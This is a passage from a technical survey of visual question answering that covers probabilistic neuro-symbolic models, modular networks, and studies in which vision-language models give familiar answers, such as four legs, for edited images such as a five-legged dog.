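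### Carrying uncertainty forward

NS-VQA gives each object one label per attribute and discards the recognizer's probabilities. If the question is "What color is the large bus?" and the recognizer gives one object a probability of 0.55 of being a truck and 0.45 of being a bus, NS-VQA records a truck. If there is no other candidate, the program finds no bus and has to guess.

P-NSVQA keeps a probability p_k that object k is the one the question refers to. It starts at 1 for every object, and each filtering step multiplies it by the recognizer's probability for the attribute:

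p_k ← p_k × P_k(attribute)

If the doubtful object has a probability of 0.9 of being large, it ends up with 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41. Another object that is almost certainly large, at 0.95, but has only a 0.05 chance of being a bus gets about 0.05. The program therefore selects the right object and reads off its color. Spatial relations become probabilities too. If x_i and x_k are the horizontal positions of two objects, the probability that k is to the left of i is

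p_left = 1 / (1 + exp(−b[(x_i − x_k) + a]))

with a = 20 and b = 0.02, so it rises smoothly as k moves further left.

The method helps because the question is evidence about what the scene contains. If someone asks about a large bus, there probably is one, so choosing the best candidate is better than choosing none. On the default data, P-NSVQA scores 95.8% and NS-VQA 92.8%. The gain is larger where recognition is harder, reaching almost seven points in the shift from easy to hard images and more than eight on reversed frequencies. The method should help much less when the recognizer is confidently wrong. If a network trained on CoGenT's condition A is 99% sure that a red cube is a cylinder, P-NSVQA will still answer "cylinder" when asked for its shape. Counting doesn't benefit in the same way, because the model has to apply a cutoff, here 0.7, to decide which objects to count.

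### The opposite ranking under style transfer

Zhang and colleagues concluded from restyled CLEVR images that neuro-symbolic models cope best with changes in appearance. On Super-CLEVR, however, the neuro-symbolic models' performance drops the most when the appearance changes. Several differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results.

The comparison between NSCL and LXMERT depends partly on the measure. NSCL scored slightly higher on the main restyled images, but it had also scored higher on the originals, and both models' scores fell by about 39% relative to where they started. NSCL had a real advantage only on the other style.

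The changes also differ in kind. Restyling changes how surfaces look but keeps their colors and adds no objects. Super-CLEVR's harder images add parts with their own colors, so a blue car may have a red door, and a recognizer has to learn which color counts as the car's. This could hurt models that need one correct label per attribute more than models that pass on many features at once. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that simple reasoning modules process visual signals worse than dense networks do.

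NSCL is the only model in both tests. LXMERT and mDETR are both pretrained transformers, but mDETR learned from labels that link phrases to image regions. Neither result therefore supports a general ranking of neuro-symbolic models and transformers by how well they handle visual change.

### Which kind of modularity helps

Module networks can divide work among their modules in several ways, and two studies with simple images compare them. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset called SQOOP, in which each image contains five scattered letters or digits and each question has the form "Is A left of S?". In the hardest version, the character named first in a training question always appears with the same second character, and the test uses all the other pairs. If every training question about "A" also concerns "S", a network can treat the pair as one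 unit and never learn to process "S" separately.

The best network has a tree layout, in which one module finds A, another finds S, and a third compares their positions. It answered almost every test question correctly. With the same three modules in a chain, each receiving the previous one's output, the network did barely better than chance. FiLM got 34.7% of the answers wrong. MAC, which attends to the words over a series of steps, got 13.7% wrong on average, but three of its 15 runs got only about 0.5% wrong. In the successful runs, some steps consistently attended to the first character and others to the second.

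A modular network therefore also needs a layout that processes the two characters separately, and training doesn't reliably find one. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network to select between the tree and the chain. When the tree's initial probability was 10%, training settled on the chain, and the network got 32% or 48% of the answers wrong, depending on the type of module. When the initial probability was 50%, it got fewer than 2% wrong. When they fixed the tree but let the modules learn which words to attend to, the average error was 27%. This fell to 2.8% when the training questions paired each character with two others instead of one, so slightly more varied questions made up for much of the structure that hadn't been fixed in advance.

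In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) found that the tree's success also depends on the images. The accuracy of two tree networks fell from over 99% to 84% and 88.5% when the training images contained only the two characters in the question.

D'Amario and colleagues then varied the stage at which the network splits into modules. Most module networks process the image with one shared encoder and split only afterwards. They instead gave each group of tasks, such as those about color or shape, its own image encoder. On colored digits with few training combinations, this design outperformed a fully shared network, sometimes by about 15 points, and also outperformed a network with a separate module for every color and digit. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help.

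On CoGenT, separate encoders raised the accuracy of a network called Vector-NMN on new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions asking for an object's shape and from 60% to 67% on questions asking for a color, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions asking whether two objects had the same shape. All these networks received the correct program for each question, so they might do worse in practice.

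A separate shape encoder still receives the colors of the image and can still learn that red means cylinder. The gray-scale recognizer in NS-VQA can't, which may explain the system's 98.4% score on the new combinations. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the gap suggests that restricting what information a module receives matters more than giving it separate weights. Some separation between modules also seems to help outside VQA. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) separated perception from navigation in a network that follows instructions in a simple grid world. With added training data, the network improved greatly on two tests of new combinations, though they stress that the problem remains very difficult even in this simple world.

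### From rendered scenes to photographs

Li and colleagues also tested their models on GQA's real photographs. mDETR scored 61.7%, a version of NSCL adapted to photographs 56.1%, P-NSVQA 39.7% and NS-VQA 39.6%. P-NSVQA and NS-VQA, which did best on rare concepts in rendered scenes, were about 22 points behind mDETR on photographs, and carrying uncertainty forward, as P-NSVQA does, gained only 0.1 points. A table with a few columns can describe a rendered bus completely, but GQA's questions cover far more kinds of objects, attributes and relations.

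The result for redundant questions did carry over to GQA. When Li and colleagues removed all redundant detail from its questions, mDETR lost 14.6 points, NS-VQA 7.0, P-NSVQA 5.8 and NSCL 2.6. Subtracting these losses from the original scores leaves NSCL at about 54% and mDETR at about 47%, so the adapted NSCL would overtake mDETR on concise questions. NS-VQA would still trail both, at about 33%.

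## Vision-language models on edited images

The models tested on CLEVR and Super-CLEVR learned mostly from the training scenes, so researchers could control what they learned by changing those scenes. A vision-language model also starts with knowledge from vast amounts of text, which researchers can't rearrange in the same way. They have instead edited pictures to contradict that knowledge, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg. These edits are covariant, like the counting edits in CV-VQA, so the model's answer should change.

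### From image patches to words

The image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, uses an encoder called SigLIP, whose patch vectors have 1,152 numbers. The language model works with vectors of its own, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A connector therefore converts each patch vector v_i into a vector that the language model can take as input. The simplest connector is a single layer of learned weights:

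h_i = W v_i + b

The language model receives these vectors together with those for the question's tokens and processes both in the same way. Its layers use attention much as LXMERT's do, except that each position can usually draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position can therefore collect information from the whole picture and question. From the vector there, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, such as "two". It adds that token to the input and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer with tokens a₁ to a_T is

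p(a₁, …, a_T | image, question) = Π_t p(a_t | image, question, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

Early-fusion designs instead train one model on text and images together.

Attention has the same limits here as in LXMERT, because the question can still determine the answer without any contribution from the picture.

Vision-language models introduce a new source of shortcuts, the text used to train their language model. Balancing a VQA dataset doesn't remove what the language model has already learned from that text, such as the usual color of bananas.

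When a model is shown a chicken and asked "How many legs does this animal have?", it can recognize the chicken and recall that chickens have two legs, without counting them. This is a context shortcut in which the rest of the chicken is the context. A blind test would not reveal it, because the question doesn't name the animal. The model may also have learned the number partly from captioned pictures, since nearly all the chickens in them have two legs.

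### One leg too many

*Vision Language Models are Biased* introduced VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 test images, most of them altered versions of familiar things. For the animal pictures, an image generator drew well-known animals from the side and then added a leg to each. People rejected the failed edits, leaving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

The paper tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of 66 unaltered pictures. When the pictures showed animals with an added leg, the models counted the legs correctly for an average of 1.0% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. GPT-4.1 gave most of the correct answers, counting correctly for 9.5% of the animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right.

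These are the averages for the five models on all seven kinds of picture:

| Subject | Change | Correct | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | One element changed, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
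| Optical illusions | About half altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The paper's overall average accuracy is 17.05%, but this includes the optical illusions, whose yes/no questions can be answered correctly half the time by guessing. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models can recall the usual numbers, but not that they can count. A model that always gave the usual number would score 100% on unaltered pictures and 0% on altered ones, which is close to the results for the animals.

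In a test with 78 participants, people counted the altered animals' legs correctly 50% of the time after a look of 0.2 seconds and 94% of the time after two seconds. They chose from a list of answers while the models had to give a number, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between people and models.

Knowledge from pretraining can't explain every error. The researchers made the patterned grids from scratch, so the models could not have learned from text or earlier pictures what a particular cell should contain. They still often gave the number that would fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

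Removing the background raised average accuracy on VLMBias from 17.05% to 38.14%, which the paper presents as evidence that backgrounds trigger the familiar answers. For the animal images, though, this meant cropping to the legs, which also removed most of the animal. The recognizable subject is therefore at least part of the trigger.

Of two later models from 2025, GPT-5 scored 30.7% overall and Grok 4 scored 17.7%. GPT-5 improved most on chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, but it still got only 4.8% of the animals right.

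### Extra ears and missing engines

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of subjects. Its dataset has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. In each pair, an image editor changed the number of one of the subject's parts, for example by giving a rabbit four ears, and kept the rest of the scene the same. People checked every pair, and the models choose from four answers.

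Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original images to 49.5% on the altered ones. The newest closed models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the originals, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered images. Two open models from 2026 scored higher on the altered images, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8 27B with 62.1%. These scores are without extended reasoning. Turning it on for four open models raised their average by 3.8 points.

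People scored 98.9% on the original pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which removes most individual mistakes, so the scores overstate how well one person would do. The small gap between the two scores still shows that the altered pictures were hardly any harder to read.

The models gave the familiar number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The familiar number therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

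But ordinary difficulty in counting also caused some of the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when there were two parts to count to 20% when there were seven or more. The models also gave the familiar number more often when the editor had removed parts (64–67% of the time) than when it had added some (22–36%).

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested whether naming the subject in the question triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The gain may be small because a leg or a feather is often enough to reveal the animal.

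Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an expected part, such as an airplane's engines, from each of 118 pictures and asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Ten models recognized the part in 93–98% of the original pictures. After its removal, the share of correct answers ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from 2026.

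The scoring may understate Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance. The model answered "clearly visible" for only 16.1% of the edited pictures, the lowest share of the ten models, and "hard to see" for another 39.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered "clearly visible" for 22.9%. With only 118 pictures, each score has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so most differences between neighboring models mean little.

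Guo and colleagues then gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. With the report in the prompt from the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose to 57.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell slightly. They treat the report as the output of a perfect detector, but the models had no evidence that it was perfect. Real detectors often miss objects, so ignoring the report may have been reasonable. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.2, the only model they tested at several levels of effort.

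### Edits that do not contradict common knowledge

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 687 pairs of pictures, 515 from computer-generated puzzles and 172 from existing math problems. The question stays the same within each pair, but the correct answer changes. In many pairs, the edit changes a detail that can't be predicted from general knowledge, such as whether a weight in a puzzle is labeled 8 kg or 4 kg.

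Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model gets both pictures right. A second measure, the collapse rate, covers only pairs where the model gets at least one picture right:

collapse rate = pairs with the same answer to both pictures / pairs with at least one correct answer

Suppose a model gets both pictures right in 70 of 100 pairs and exactly one right in another 20. In 12 of those 20, it gives the same answer for both pictures. Its pair accuracy is 70%, and its collapse rate is 12/90, or about 13%.

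Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models with the two pictures in separate conversations. They also tested some of them in a single conversation, where the model had already answered the first question when it received the edited picture:

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Pair accuracy, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 81.2% | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 80.2% | 6.8% | 49.3% |
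| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 78.6% | 5.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 77.1% | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 57.2% | 13.1% | 52.1% |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | 52.5% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 41.6% | 2.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 26.5% | 47.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

The best models of 2026 usually change their answer when the evidence changes, while GPT-4o repeated its answer in half of the pairs where it got at least one answer right. Some of this progress could come from better puzzle solving, because a model that solves both puzzles in a pair cannot give the same answer twice.

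A low collapse rate doesn't mean a model is good at the task. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate but solved fewer than half the pairs. The measure also ignores empty answers, so a model that runs out of space before answering isn't counted as collapsing.

Qwen3.6-Plus lost 31 points when its earlier answer was still in the conversation. The model uses that answer as part of the text from which it generates the next one, so the earlier answer can mislead the model even when it has no prior knowledge of the puzzle.

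### Failing to see the change and failing to use it

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may lack any usable information about the fifth leg, or it may have the information and still answer from memory. Better image encoders would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested whether LLaVA-OneVision's image encoder, SigLIP, detects an extra leg on a mammal. A simple classifier, trained on the average of SigLIP's patch vectors for each picture, told four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.7% because it answered "four" for nearly every picture. The paper concludes that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected.

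That conclusion is plausible, but the test does not establish it. Each picture of a five-legged animal is an edited picture of a four-legged one, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the edit. It also had 5,598 labeled training pictures for this one distinction. Cropping the pictures to the legs made LLaVA-OneVision answer "four" less often (78.3%), but its accuracy fell to 42.0%.

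#### Tracing the count through the layers

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced information inside the language model. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who built iBOWIMG.) They used 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures from VLMBias and mainly studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025. It answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 it got right, it gave the same answer after the edit.

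For each layer, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the true count from the vector at the last position of the input. In 49.8% of the cases where the model's final answer was the familiar number, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure was 62.5%. Later layers increasingly favored the familiar number.

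The true count seems to have been available inside the model in about half the failures. The probes did not clearly find it in the rest, which may be failures of perception. The estimate of half could be too high, because a case counts if any one of many layers meets the standard.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on the normal picture but, at one layer, replaced the vector at the last position with the vector from the edited picture. They measured the margin, which is the output's score for the edited picture's true count minus its score for the familiar count. If the replacement vector contains information that affects the answer, the margin should rise.

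Doing this in the early and middle layers had little effect. It raised the margin by an average of 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the end. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step.

The extra leg affects the output, but usually not enough to change the answer. The margin is the logarithm of the odds of the true count against the familiar one, so a rise of 0.301 multiplies those odds by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If the model gave the true count a probability of 10% and the familiar one 90%, the edit would raise the true count's probability only to about 13%.

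The small effect in the earlier layers is harder to interpret. Information about the legs may still be at the positions of the image patches there, and those still come from the normal picture. The experiment therefore shows that usable information about the legs reaches the last position late, but it does not prove that the model ignores the legs until layer 27. Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment only on the 3-billion-parameter model. In two other models, though, changes in the probes' predictions also became closely linked to changes in the output only in the later layers.

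#### When a hint removes the familiar answer

A simpler test in *Vision Language Models are Biased* separates the two failures for o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The researchers showed each model a normal animal and a five-legged one, both with verified labels, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Model (2025) | Correct, no help | Familiar answer, no help | Correct, with hint | Familiar answer, with hint |
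|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 97.3% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 79.7% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

GPT-4.1 could often count the legs once the hint gave it a reason not to rely on memory. The hint also removed most of o4-mini's familiar answers, but nearly 79% of its answers were now other wrong numbers, so its problem was probably at least partly visual.

VISTA would not necessarily avoid either failure, because its sensor is itself a vision-language model and could answer "four".

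### Examples in the prompt and other remedies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried adding more worked examples to the prompt without further training the model. Their five tasks cover counting legs, naming colors and shapes, and judging directions and spatial relations. Each picture either fits common expectations or violates them. The same image generator made both kinds, so a model can't tell them apart just by recognizing that a picture was generated.

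With 16 examples, including both kinds of picture where possible, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on pictures that violated expectations and 2.9 on pictures that fit them. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the first kind and lost 1.6 on the second. Models of about this size from four other families also improved overall, with Qwen3.5 27B gaining the most at 30.3 points. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL gained less.

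If the examples had only taught the answer format, both kinds of picture should have benefited about equally. Wang and colleagues instead treat the model as having several ways to answer, s, and suggest that the examples D change how likely it is to use each one:

p(answer | image, question, D) = Σ_s p(answer | image, question, s) × p(s | image, question, D)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it counts a dog's legs, and otherwise answers "four" from memory. If it counts 10% of the time, it will be right on 8% of five-legged dogs and 98% of normal ones. If examples make it count half the time, these figures become 40% and 90%. The model does better on edited pictures and worse on normal ones, although it counts no more accurately than before.

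With examples, accuracy on edited animals in the leg-counting task rose by 32.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 29.4 for the largest, while accuracy on normal animals fell by 7.0 and 6.3. Anyone using examples with ordinary photographs would need to consider that loss. The examples also show that unusual animals are common in the test, useful information that a model would not have elsewhere.

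In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, two examples without the hint raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.5% to 25.3%, which contradicts the paper's claim that examples do not help. The examples did very little for o4-mini, whose responses sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right.

Telling a model to look carefully helps even less. On VLMBias, telling models to ignore prior knowledge raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check again raised it by 2.7. On CounterCount, warning models that some pictures might be altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

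Showing the relevant region more clearly helps some models. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested crops, enlarged details and outlines on PriVE-Bench, a set of original and edited pictures in five domains, including clothing and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the edited pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Crops and enlarged details improved the accuracy of these two models, both from 2025, but on average had little effect on several open models or lowered their accuracy. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, so some of the errors on edited pictures may come from the wording.

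Training a model to point at objects worked much better for counting legs. Moondream-2B, a small open model, lists the coordinates of each object it finds, and the length of the list is the count. It got 74.4% of the VLMBias animals right, far more than any of the large commercial models, but only 1.8% of the game boards and none of the patterned grids.

### Why these scores are not everyday error rates

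The researchers chose five-legged dogs, which are rare, because a model that recalls the usual number of legs will get them wrong. To estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, we also need to know how often such unusual pictures occur there. In CounterCount, average accuracy was 42.1 points lower on altered pictures than on originals. That gap would lower overall accuracy by about 0.04 points if one picture in a thousand had an unusual number of parts, and by about 21 points if half did.

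Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, turned this reasoning into a method for choosing a model. To measure how much a model relies on the surrounding scene, which may suggest the wrong answer, they erased an object from a photograph but kept the things usually found with it. They then asked the model a yes/no question about whether the object was there. Their measure was the model's error rate for erased objects minus its error rate for unrelated absent objects in the same edited photographs.

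For example, suppose we erase the keyboards from pictures of desks. If a model wrongly reports a keyboard 30% of the time and a giraffe 5% of the time, its reliance is 0.25. The predicted error on a new kind of data is

predicted error = source error + Σ_j R_j d_j

where the source error is the model's error on questions without misleading cues, R_j is its reliance on cue j, and d_j is the share of new questions on which that cue misleads. Take model A, with a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.4, and model B, with 10% and 0.1. If 2% of the questions mislead, A's predicted error is 5.8% and B's is 10.2%. If half mislead, the figures are 25% and 15%, so the better choice depends on where we plan to use the model.

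Mohammad and Younis found that the scene was misleading for about 2% of questions about randomly chosen objects and 7% of human-written questions about objects in VQA v2, compared with 50% or 80% in their deliberately difficult test sets. They ranked 18 models by error on random objects and again by false reports of objects that the scene suggests, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15). A test made only of misleading pictures can therefore give the wrong ranking for everyday use as well as the wrong error rate. Such a test may still be more relevant for building inspections that check whether safety equipment is missing.

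Reliance measured on edited pictures predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, even after the researchers accounted for each model's general tendency to answer "yes".

Mohammad and Younis also ran placebo edits to test whether the editing itself changes the answers. On two models, these had about a tenth of the effect of erasing the object the question was about. In the visual entailment study of Qwen3.5-9B, edits that removed nothing had about two-thirds of the effect of erasing an irrelevant object. The fractions aren't directly comparable, because erasing the object a question is about should have a large effect. But their placebo result makes it unlikely that editing traces explain most of the reliance Mohammad and Younis measured.

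In a test planned in advance, the researchers used new images from two other datasets, with misleading scenes for 80% of the questions. Models chosen by source error alone had an average error of 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for models chosen by predicted error. On COCO, the method did not reduce the error, although the researchers had predicted it would. The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labeled examples from the new setting to calibrate the estimate of how often the scene misleads. The researchers scored only open models. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to check labels but did not test it.

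A model that relies little on one cue may still rely heavily on another. Mohammad and Younis also measured how much models relied on text pasted into the image that denied a visible object was there. Across 18 models, this reliance had a correlation of −0.34 with reliance on the scene, and the margin of error included zero.
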